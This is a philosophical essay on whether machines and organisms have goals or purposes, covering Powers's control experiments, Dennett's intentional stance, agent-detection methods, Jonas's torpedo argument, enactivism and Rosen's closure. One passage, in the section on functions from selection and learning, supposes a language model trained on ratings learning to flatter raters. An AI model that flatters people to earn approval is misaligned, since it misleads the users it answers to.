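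In this version, the cat acts to make what it sees match an internal reference, the sight of a mouse within reach, and it needs no signal from an actual mouse. The thermostat qualifies because its dial sets a reference. The marble and the Sun seem not to qualify, because neither has a part that could be reset without changing the rest of the system. This is probably the best form of the feedback definition. It keeps the conclusion that Rosenblueth and his colleagues reached in 1943 but gives up their method, which was to ignore the inside of the object. It is also harder to apply to a cat than to a thermostat, whose reference value is on the dial. The cat's has to be inferred, usually from its behaviour, and its behaviour at the empty hole is still consistent with waiting for a bird.

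## Are goals in the system or in the observer's description?

In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) proposed to discover an animal's reference values by interfering. The observer guesses which variable the animal is holding steady and pushes on it, gently enough for the animal to push back. If the variable moves as far as the push alone would take it, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, the observer tries other kinds of push. If none of them moves it much, the animal is probably controlling the variable, and the value it keeps returning to is the reference value.

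### Six experiments with a handle

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reported six experiments that apply this idea to people. A practised subject sat at a screen with one hand on a handle. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down, and sixty times a second a computer set its position by a sum:

$$\text{cursor} = \text{handle} + \text{disturbance}$$

The disturbance was a number that drifted at random, and subjects could detect it only through the cursor.

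Powers first asked subjects to hold the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute, and they typically strayed by about 2% of full scale. Because the cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance, subjects could keep it near zero only by moving the handle to mirror the disturbance. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance, which subjects couldn't see, was normally above 0.99 in size. The cursor they were watching had a correlation below 0.1 with either of them. A psychologist who looked for the cause of the hand movements among their correlates would therefore have ruled out the cursor.

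When Powers let the subjects choose where to hold the cursor, they held it there just as well, so the apparatus didn't set the reference value. He also asked them to move the cursor in a slow, regular rhythm. The hand moved in the same rhythm until the disturbance began, after which the cursor kept its rhythm but the hand's movements became irregular. In a fourth experiment, he made the relation between handle and cursor a curve instead of a straight line. Most subjects didn't notice, and their hands traced the inverse of the curve. Anyone who plotted hand position against disturbance would have found what looked like a law of human behaviour, but its shape came from the curve Powers had programmed into the computer.

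The last two experiments concern the problem of multiple goals. Powers put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and a handle that moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. A subject could use the handle to hold any single cursor still, keep an odd and an even cursor a fixed distance apart, keep three in a straight line, or keep three at a fixed angle. There are sixteen such possible goals, and every hand movement affects all of them.

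For each cursor, Powers compared how much it varied with how much it would have varied if the person had moved their hand without regard to it. His index is zero when the two amounts are equal and negative when the cursor varies less than expected. The index typically ran from −4 to −9 for a cursor under control, and came close to zero over ten minutes for the others. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard ended control, but covering the others made no difference.

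The cardboard check matters because a marble in a bowl also resists a push. Powers counts a variable as controlled only if the system senses it, and a marble has no sensor to cover.

Powers's test can also show that a device controls something other than what its owner cares about. When a reading lamp warms a thermostat, the thermostat's strip stays at about 20 °C while the room goes cold. By the test, the thermostat controls the temperature of its strip, and it controls the temperature of the room, which the owner cares about, only while the two agree.

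Someone could lift the cat away from the mousehole and see whether it goes back. If it does, it is controlling its distance from the hole, but this doesn't explain why the cat wants to be there.

### Goals that serve other goals

Powers and colleagues answer such questions with a hierarchy of feedback loops. The lowest loops work the muscles, and a higher loop acts by setting the reference values of the loops below it. Yin explains that if the higher loop commanded the muscles directly, the lower loop would sense the forced movement as an error and cancel it. For example, a driver who has drifted out of her lane changes the angle at which she wants the steering wheel. That changes where she wants her hands, and the loops in her arms move them there.

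We move up the hierarchy by asking why and down it by asking how. Powers and colleagues point out that an outside observer could describe the same behaviour correctly at many levels. This removes some of the uncertainty about the cat, which may be staying near the hole, trying to catch a mouse and staving off hunger all at once.

The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and Powers and colleagues end it with a set of bodily states whose reference values come from the genes. When one of these states departs from its reference value, a separate system begins to rewire the loops at random. The larger the error, the faster it rewires them. It slows down when an arrangement happens to reduce the error, and the arrangements that last are the learned goals.

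This theory leaves the inborn values unexplained. Natural selection presumably accounts for them, but it isn't a feedback loop with a reference value of its own. The theory also does little to explain why a person learns one goal instead of another that would have served the body as well. It predicts that a hunger striker's goals will reorganise faster and faster as she weakens, but because the reorganisation is random, it doesn't predict whether she will eat.

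### Dennett's three stances

For Powers, a purpose is a signal inside the organism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead with an observer trying to predict what something will do. From 1971 he distinguished three ways to make such predictions. An observer who takes the physical stance works out a chess computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the computer will work as its makers intended and consults the program. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player who knows the position and wants to win, and looks for the best move. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance.

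The 1943 phrase "may be interpreted" already suggested a similar view, which invites the objection that the goals are only in the interpreter's head. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid. Anyone who notices gliders can predict far ahead with very little work, without calculating every cell, and will be wrong only when something gets in a glider's way. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind. He accepted that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person, each making some wrong predictions, with no deeper fact to show which was right.

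Critics object that the intentional stance fits almost anything. Dennett raised the case of a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that this description adds nothing to what we could already predict. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the same reasoning to a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "heat when it is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short, and Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

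This is a reasonable answer to the lectern example, but it makes having a goal depend on how much effort a description saves, which varies with who is predicting. If every system that pursues a goal had to have an internal model of the world, such a model would be firmer evidence.

### Does a good regulator have to contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a proof titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator produces outcomes with the lowest entropy, meaning they vary least.

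If it is 0, 10 or 20 °C outside and a heater can add 20, 10 or 0 degrees, a regulator that matches each temperature with the right response always gets 20 °C, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If the regulator had two identical boilers, each able to add 20 degrees, and chose between them at random when it is 0 °C outside, the outcome would be just as steady, but the random choice would add needless complexity. Conant and Ashby proved that in the simplest of the best regulators, each state of the system determines one response. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives the result in its usual form, that the regulator is a homomorphic image of the system, which is roughly a copy that may merge some of the system's states into one.

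The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates what they proved. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, observe that the proof covers only some good regulators and leaves out the coin-tosser, which is also good. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, whereas a thermostat detects the weather only through its effect on the room. A "model" here can be just a table that pairs weather with responses, and if one response suits all weathers, the table has a single entry. "Good" means only that the outcome has as little entropy as possible, so a regulator that always keeps a room at 5 °C counts as good because the room's temperature has zero entropy. Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

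Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. A small thermostat shows how. Let the room warm by one degree per step when the heater is on and cool by one degree when it is off, and let the thermostat switch on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. From 19 °C with the heater on, the pair runs through the cycle

$$(\text{on},19)\to(\text{on},20)\to(\text{off},21)\to(\text{off},20)\to(\text{on},19)$$

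and never leaves the range from 19 to 21 °C, which the observer has chosen as the goal.

When the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, the room is at 20 or 21 °C. An observer can treat these pairs of temperatures as the thermostat's beliefs, which change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it for one step can infer that it is now at 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then registers 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is true. Otherwise, the thermostat stays on, and "19 or 20" is true. In either case, the new belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but the theory permits forgetting.

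Virgo and colleagues proved that a deterministic system that moves in steps can stay within the goal range if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its surroundings that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. Unlike the 1970 proof, theirs doesn't require the regulator to be simple or to have complete information.

However, the attributed beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so its single belief, which amounts to "the door is where it should be, and will be next time", never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the attributed beliefs and wishes are the facts about regulation "in disguise". The theorem therefore shows that the intentional stance will fit any system that regulates, but it can't show that a regulator has something inside it that makes its goals real.

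### A cart that follows a rule or seeks a square

Orseau and colleagues tried to calculate when the intentional stance is worth adopting. For example, a cart might move up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a grid of plain, striped and dotted tiles with a coloured square in each corner. The cart may be a device with a table that gives one direction for each kind of tile, which allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tables. Or it may be an agent taking the shortest route to one of the four coloured squares.

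The cart goes right over plain tiles, up over striped ones and left over dotted ones until it reaches the red square, and walls make this the only shortest route. One table in 64 produces that path, and so does one goal in four. If the observer began with no preference between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/64} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94$$

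Orseau and colleagues used a larger grid and about 10¹⁴ tables, and they allowed both agents and devices to make mistakes. When the moving object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. The odds of an agent were nearly 100,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to get to and no simple table would have led there. After a hundred random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither hypothesis described the moves well.

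The answer depends on what the observer expects beforehand. People who build carts want them to arrive somewhere, so an observer might give the table that leads to the red square a prior probability of one in four. The probability that the cart is an agent would then fall from 0.94 to 0.5. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what the system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In the example, one could rewire the cart so that the command "right" moves it left, then give it time to adapt. The cart will change its commands if it seeks the red square, but not if it follows a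 table.

Their own example is a mouse between two squares on an icy floor. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures change places, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Its sensitivity to both changes shows that its choice is about getting cheese.

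On this definition a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The thermostat alone passes Powers's test but fails theirs, because Powers disturbs the variable, whereas they change how the thermostat's action affects that variable.

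*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. By its definition, as quoted in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal predicts it well. Suppose that at each step one of the cart's four possible moves is best for reaching the red square. If the cart always makes that move, the hypothesis saves two bits per move compared with guessing. If it does so 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other three, the saving is 0.64 bits. If all its moves are random, the saving is zero. This too measures what the cart does, so the table-follower also scores two bits on the path to the red square.

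### Every deterministic system is perfect at something

These methods all assume that some systems have goals and others don't, or that systems have them to different degrees. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examined that assumption mathematically. They describe a system purely by its outward behaviour, as something that produces an output with some probability, receives an input, and becomes a new system of the same kind with new probabilities. This definition is coinductive, which means it specifies what happens at each step and lets the steps go on forever. An inductive definition instead builds objects up from a starting point, as the whole numbers are built from zero. They then couple the system to an environment in which an event called success may occur at any step. A system is optimal if no other has a better chance of succeeding at least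 once.

They proved that a system is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment. For the cart that follows a table, the environment can lay down tiles at random and stop at a random moment, and the goal can be that every move so far has matched the table. The cart always succeeds, and any system that would behave differently sometimes fails. A system that behaves randomly can't be uniquely optimal, because always making the best of its possible moves would do at least as well.

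The result doesn't hold for systems with limited abilities. In game theory's absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed the first. She never gets home if she always turns off or never does, but she gets home a quarter of the time if she tosses a coin at each exit. So for drivers without memory, a random policy can be the only best one.

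McGregor and colleagues also proved that a system that is optimal now stays optimal after each input and output, though for an updated environment. The update resembles how a rational person revises beliefs given evidence, except that it assumes success has not yet occurred. So a system described only by its behaviour can appear to have beliefs as well as a goal.

They think this calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. It refutes the view that a thing has a goal whenever it behaves as a perfect pursuer of that goal would. It is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues, because the goal "match the table" takes as long to state as the table itself, while "reach the red square" is short. A preference for short descriptions can still separate the two carts in many cases, but the observer has to supply that preference.

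### Four choices and a missing cheese

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, make the observer's contribution their main thesis. They take agency to require a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what happens. Then they argue that each of these depends on a choice:

- The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
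- Whether an action originates in the system depends on which variables one includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had noted about their own method.
- Any behaviour is consistent with the goal of a system to which all outcomes are equally good, so some further principle has to rule out empty goals.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if only a change of rule counts.

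Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof for later. The argument shows that someone has to choose, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is weaker, because some are plainly better than others. For example, drawing a cat's boundary halfway along its body leads to poor predictions of what the cat will do.

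Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They consider a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so every route is equally good, and looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering about. The cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that their measure gives zero for any goal that a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese.

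They also ask what exactly the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later, and an experimenter can always divide the goal more finely. But each division suggests a test. If someone swaps the cheddar for cream cheese and the mouse loses interest, "any cheese" is the wrong description of its goal. Tests will never rule out every description but one, but scientists can seldom do that with any hypothesis.

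Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from the weights. Giving each network examples from both tasks and seeing which it sorts better would also test a fact about the network.

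### Relative, as velocity is

A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the seats and 31 relative to the platform. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but nobody concludes from this that motion is unreal. Each frame has one right answer, and adding the train's speed to the velocity relative to the seats gives the velocity relative to the platform.

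Goals often meet the first of these conditions. Once an observer has said where the thermostat ends, which variable to watch and how to disturb it, anyone can measure whether the variable holds steady. If the thermostat is next to a reading lamp, the strip's temperature holds steady but the room's doesn't. An observer who picks the strip doesn't contradict one who picks the room. Virgo and colleagues similarly say that the stance is optional but that the patterns that make it possible are a real property of the system.

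The second condition is harder to meet. We can convert a passenger's speed relative to a train into speed relative to the ground by adding the train's speed. Nobody has a comparable rule for converting "it seeks the red square" into "it follows the table", and until someone supplies one, "reference frame" is partly a metaphor.

The view that goals exist only in an observer's description also leads to a regress. Observers adopt the intentional stance because they want to predict something. That want is a goal, so it would exist only in the description of a second observer, who would need a third. Velocity is relative too, but it doesn't depend on an observer, since two rocks in empty space have a velocity relative to each other whether or not anyone measures it. Including the observer's choices in the claim avoids the regress. "With this boundary and this variable, the system cancels disturbances"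 is true or false of a cat even when no one is observing it.

This works for boundaries and variables, but not for everything the observer contributes. Virgo and colleagues write that the goal range specifies what should happen, and that they don't expect this to be a physical property of the system. Powers's test can establish that a thermostat holds its strip at 20 °C, but not that 12 °C would be a failure. For that, someone has to want the room warmer, and whether the system itself could want this is a further question.

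## Does a machine that pursues a goal have a purpose of its own?

Many philosophers think that a machine can hold a variable steady against every disturbance and still have no purpose except its owner's. Hans Jonas gave the classic argument for this view in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), aimed mainly at the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. A purpose is intrinsic if it belongs to the system itself, and derived if the system has it only through a designer or user. Jonas thought that animals have intrinsic purposes but that no amount of feedback would give a torpedo one.

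### Jonas on the torpedo

Jonas objected that if a goal is a final condition, as stated in the 1943 paper, then death is the goal of life, since every animal ends up dead, and maximum entropy is the goal of nature. This is a good objection to the 1943 wording, but it doesn't work against the later version, which puts a reference value inside the system. Nothing in an animal's body senses how far it is from death and closes the gap, and its feedback loops push it away from death. A thermostat also has a goal without a final condition, since it keeps switching for as long as it has power.

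Jonas next asked what moves the torpedo towards the ship. He accepted that the torpedo differs from a falling stone, because the ship's noise acts as a message rather than a pull, and the torpedo uses its own energy to turn. But tracing the message through the torpedo reveals only ordinary mechanisms. A microphone trips a relay, the relay connects a battery, and the battery drives the motor that turns the rudder. Each part runs down, as a clock spring does, and none of them has the ship as its goal.

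If running down disqualifies the torpedo from having a purpose of its own, it also disqualifies a cat. Attaching a phosphate group to glucose, the first step in using it, takes about 14 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions. A cell gets this energy by splitting ATP, its usual energy carrier, which releases about 30 kilojoules per mole. Together the two reactions release free energy, so they run down as the torpedo does, and so does every other process in the cell once the reactions that drive it are included.

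If a man inside a torpedo watches a ship and steers toward it, the purpose of hitting the ship is his, and nobody would say that the hull and propeller share it. If a microphone and a linkage to the rudder replace him, then according to the cyberneticians the torpedo as a whole has the purpose. Jonas replied that the linkage replaces only the connection between the pilot's senses and his hands. The pilot's purpose left with him, he argued, and it can't have spread to a hull and propeller that didn't have it while he was aboard.

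So for Jonas the torpedo serves a purpose without having one of its own. Rosenblueth and Wiener had raised the danger of a weapon pursuing the wrong people, and that danger was real. German crews who fired the first acoustic torpedoes had orders to dive at once and keep silent, in case the weapon turned towards their own propellers. A torpedo that does this no longer serves the navy's purpose, but that doesn't show it has a purpose of its own, because a tool can fail to serve its user's purpose without having one, as a hammer does when it hits the user's thumb.

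### The pilot's cells and the cybernetician's reasons

Taken as a proof, the pilot argument commits the fallacy of composition. It infers that the whole has no purpose because its parts have none, but wholes often have properties that their parts lack. Water is liquid, for example, although no single water molecule is. The argument's reasoning would also show that the pilot has no purpose, because no cell in the pilot's brain wants to sink a ship.

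Jonas can fall back on a more modest argument. A whole gets new properties from particular relations among its parts, so anyone who claims such a property should say which relation produces it. For example, molecules form a liquid when they hold together but can still slide past one another. The cyberneticians said that feedback produces purpose, but the pilot's case shows what this explanation omits. He might surrender, lose his nerve, or decide that the war is wrong, because hitting the ship matters to him only as part of a life in which other things matter too. The linkage does only the job he did for the navy. This doesn't prove that no machine could have a purpose of its own, but it shows that copying the pilot's steering isn't enough to give it one.

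Jonas also accused the cyberneticians of exempting themselves from their own theory. They explained everyone's behaviour by feedback, yet they presented their theory as true and expected readers to accept it for good reasons. The suspicion is that if the theory applies to them too, they believe it because of how signals happened to circulate in their heads, and reasons play no part.

That suspicion is mistaken, because a belief can have both causes and reasons. When a pocket calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8, the currents in its circuits fully explain the display. The answer is still right, and not by luck, because the same circuits would have produced 63 for 7 × 9. A causal account discredits a belief when it shows that the person would have held it whatever the facts were. Someone who believes it is Tuesday only because they took a pill that causes that belief should become less confident when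 they learn about the pill. But an account of how their optic nerve works gives them no reason to doubt a belief they formed by looking at a calendar. Cyberneticians can therefore include themselves in a causal account without contradiction.

A fairer criticism is that the theory is incomplete. Wiener and his colleagues wanted to get things right, and their definition of purpose covers their steering towards that goal but doesn't explain why it mattered to them.

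### Creatures of need

Jonas argued that living things are "creatures of need". A feedback machine continues to exist when it stops running, but an animal has to keep replacing the matter of its body or it dies. Food therefore matters to the animal, whereas a target ship doesn't matter to a torpedo. In Jonas's view, this concern, which animals feel as hunger or fear, connects their perceptions to their movements, while in a torpedo only a mechanism connects the sensors to the steering.

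Some organisms do seem to rest. A dried tardigrade, a tiny animal, has almost no metabolism but can revive in water years later, and clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years. A defender of Jonas could call these states pauses in a life that otherwise depends on activity, but then the contrast with a switched-off machine is less sharp than Jonas made it.

Flames raise the opposite problem, because a flame must keep taking in fuel or go out, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a purpose. The usual answer is that an organism makes the things that keep it going. Enzymes in a cell speed up the reactions that produce more enzymes, and the membrane holds in the molecules from which the cell builds more membrane. A candle flame melts its wax but makes neither the wax nor the wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make this distinction in *A Matter of Time*. They note that a flame, a hurricane,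 a thermostat and a cell can all keep up a stable pattern, but that the standards by which they persist have different origins. They add that this difference doesn't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

In 1790 Immanuel Kant described organisms as things whose parts produce one another, and concluded that we can't help judging them as if they had purposes. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis and insisted that it involved no purpose. Varela later changed his mind. In "Life after Kant" (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela drew on Jonas to argue that a self-producing system has a purpose of its own, which is to continue, and that things around it are good or bad for it depending on whether they serve that purpose. Sugar, for example, has value as food only because organisms such as bacteria live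 on it. This account is called enactive because it holds that organisms bring about, or enact, the meaning their surroundings have for them.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production does not distinguish better from worse. Suppose two cells each have four units of stored energy and will die at zero. One is gaining a unit a minute and the other is losing one. Both are producing themselves, so by that standard they are doing equally well. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to register whether one's state is moving towards or away from the limits of survival, and to reverse dangerous trends. If the declining cell is adaptive, it starts looking for food while it still has four units left.

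A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low does something similar, but it fails Di Paolo's conditions because it doesn't produce itself. Its battery limit is therefore only a feature of a manufactured product. Adaptivity explains how a system maintains itself, but the claim that it does so for its own sake still depends entirely on self-production.

Pacific salmon make it harder to accept that all of an organism's purposes derive from its own continuation. They stop feeding, swim up a river, spawn and die within weeks. If the claim were true, spawning wouldn't be one of their purposes, even though they put all their remaining energy into it. Enactivists can widen the self to include the lineage, but a lineage doesn't have needs such as hunger, as an organism does.

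### Functions from selection and learning

Ruth Millikan's 1984 account can explain spawning because it bases functions on history instead of need. Salmon spawn because ancestors that spawned left descendants, so producing offspring is what Millikan calls the proper function of spawning. Her account resembles Larry Wright's account of goals, but it doesn't require an activity to have a strong tendency to produce the result it is for. For example, sperm are for fertilising an egg, even though nearly all of them fail to do so.

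This gives a standard of success and failure without metabolism or feeling. It doesn't yet answer Jonas, because a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't want anything, so having a function may be another way of serving a purpose without having one.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to say when an internal state becomes a system's own reason for acting. He required that learning have connected the state to a movement because of what the state indicates. A moth that dives when it hears a bat doesn't qualify. Natural selection explains why moths with that wiring exist, but nothing that happened to this moth explains its wiring. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on does qualify, because the connection between the light and food changed the rat. The thermostat's metal strip also controls the heater because of what the strip indicates, but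 only because an electrician knew what it indicated and connected it to the heater.

Engineers now build machines that meet Dretske's condition without such an electrician. Suppose a heating controller has to judge whether a room is too warm (r = 1) or too cold (r = −1) from two sensors that each read 1 or −1. It adds up the readings s₁ and s₂, multiplied by weights w₁ and w₂, and after each trial it changes both weights in proportion to its error:

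$$\Delta w_i = 0.1\,(r - w_1 s_1 - w_2 s_2)\,s_i$$

The first sensor is in the room and is always right. The second is in another building and is right about the room half the time. If both weights start at 0.5, each trial on average moves w₁ a tenth of the way to 1 and w₂ a tenth of the way to 0. After twenty trials, the weights average 0.94 and 0.06. Nobody specified which sensor the controller should use, and the first came to control the heater because of what it indicates.

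Large neural networks learn by a more elaborate version of this rule, so on Dretske's account they seem to have a stronger claim than the moth to reasons of their own. But companies run many copies of a trained network, and the copies did none of the learning, so by Dretske's standard they are in the same position as the moth. Millikan's account is more favourable to the copies, because copying passes on a proper function much as reproduction does.

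Training can also give a machine a function that its makers didn't want. Suppose people rate a language model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. If the raters favor flattering answers, the model will come to flatter because such answers earned high ratings. In Wright's and Millikan's sense, it then does something for the sake of a result that no designer or user had in mind, whereas Jonas's torpedo served only the navy's purpose.

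Someone who sides with Jonas will answer that the ratings mean nothing to the model. The engineer decided which outcomes would strengthen the model's connections, whereas food strengthens the rat's connections because the rat is hungry. The rat didn't choose to be hungry, and natural selection fixed what would reward it. But a rat that goes without food starves, while a model with poor ratings only ends up with different weights. The two traditions disagree mainly about whether that difference matters to having a purpose, and facts about training don't settle the question.

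### What matters before there is a problem

Enactivists usually add that a living thing can do something no program can. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the strongest current version of this argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that organisms have to decide what is relevant before they face any well-defined problem. A program works in what they call a small world, where someone has already fixed the symbols, the permitted operations and what counts as a solution. Organisms live in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and there is no list of what might matter. Even water poses different problems for different organisms. A paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and has to deal with the flow around its body.

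For the cat at the mousehole, the scratching behind the wall matters and the draught may too, but the wallpaper doesn't. With only twenty features, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which to take into account. Rules of thumb help, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that an animal can apply one only after recognising what kind of situation it is in, and to do that it must already have picked out the relevant features. A program that searched for the best set of features would need a definition of which sets to search, and choosing that definition raises the same kind of problem again, without end. They add that the features can't be listed in advance and have no property in common. Since organisms still pick out the relevant features, they conclude that organisms don't do it by computing.

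They again rely on the premise about need. What is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, and its most basic goal comes from the fact that it can die. As they put it, "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". In their view, an algorithm wants nothing, so the problem of relevance never arises for it. They accept that a program may imitate parts of the process but deny that it could capture all of it.

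The argument from regress proves too much, because if every choice of what to attend to required an earlier choice, organisms couldn't begin either. Jaeger and colleagues' own example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poisons without deliberating about which chemicals to consider. Habits inherited from countless generations of trial and error stop the regress, and a program can also start with something already in place. The heating controller's weights, for example, shifted until one sensor had hardly any effect, without the controller ever choosing between lists of sensors.

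Jaeger and colleagues would say that the controller's frame came from a programmer, who supplied the two sensors and the measure of error. That is true, but a bacterium also gets its receptors from its ancestors. They must explain why an inherited frame can be the bacterium's own while a programmed one can't be the machine's, and their reason is that the bacterium's frame helps to keep it alive. So the regress adds little to Jonas's argument about need, and on its own it doesn't show that relevance is beyond computation. Their appeal to Kurt Gödel doesn't show it either. Gödel proved that certain formal systems of arithmetic leave some truths unprovable, which applies to the habits of animals only by analogy.

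Other researchers have used the same theory of relevance to guide the design of programs. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns it into computational principles for organising texts too large for a language model to handle all at once. If a program built on these principles picks out the right passages, that is at least evidence about how much of the process a program can carry out, even though Jaeger and colleagues could call the result mimicry.

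### Can a program make its own maker?

Jaeger and colleagues have a second argument, which they take from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In Rosen's model of a cell, metabolism f turns nutrients A into products B. A repair process Φ uses the products to renew the metabolism, and the products in turn renew the repair process:

$$B = f(A), \qquad f = \Phi(B), \qquad \Phi = B(f)$$

Something inside the system makes each of the processes. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings a thing about. He argued that no computer could simulate it, because a program would have to define f in terms of Φ, Φ in terms of B and B in terms of f, and would never finish.

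Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, had shown fifteen years earlier that computers handle such circles routinely. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs, and that can compute whatever any computer can. Substituting the equations into one another leaves a single condition on f:

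$$f = \big(f(A)\,(f)\big)\,\big(f(A)\big)$$

This has the form f = M(f), and the lambda calculus has a standard device that solves every equation of that form. One trivial solution is a function that returns itself whatever its input. B, f and Φ are then all that same function, all three equations hold, and the program is one line long.

Mossio and colleagues say that their solution isn't biologically interesting and only proves that solutions exist. They also reject the claim, which Jaeger and colleagues repeat in a newer form, that circles of mutual definition are beyond computation, since programming languages are full of them. But the one-line program isn't alive, which suggests that Rosen's equations leave out whatever is special about cells. Mossio and colleagues accept that no computation produces the processor it runs on, and that life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as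 the chaotic dynamics of the fluid inside cells.

Jaeger and colleagues describe a "starting problem", in which none of a cell's processes can run until all the others are present. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's proof treats living systems as if they had no history and their material made no difference, assumptions that enactivists in particular should reject. Once time is taken into account, the circular dependence becomes a sequence in which today's enzymes make tomorrow's. The starting problem also looks less severe, because a cell gets a full set of working parts from its parent, and a simulation can begin with a full set too.

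López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, use a set of communicating automata to model the refined version of Rosen's system that Jaeger and colleagues rely on. They still conclude that life goes beyond ordinary computation. Their automaton counts how often each catalyst has worked and shuts down when the count reaches a limit. Any computer can do that, so their conclusion must rest on something else.

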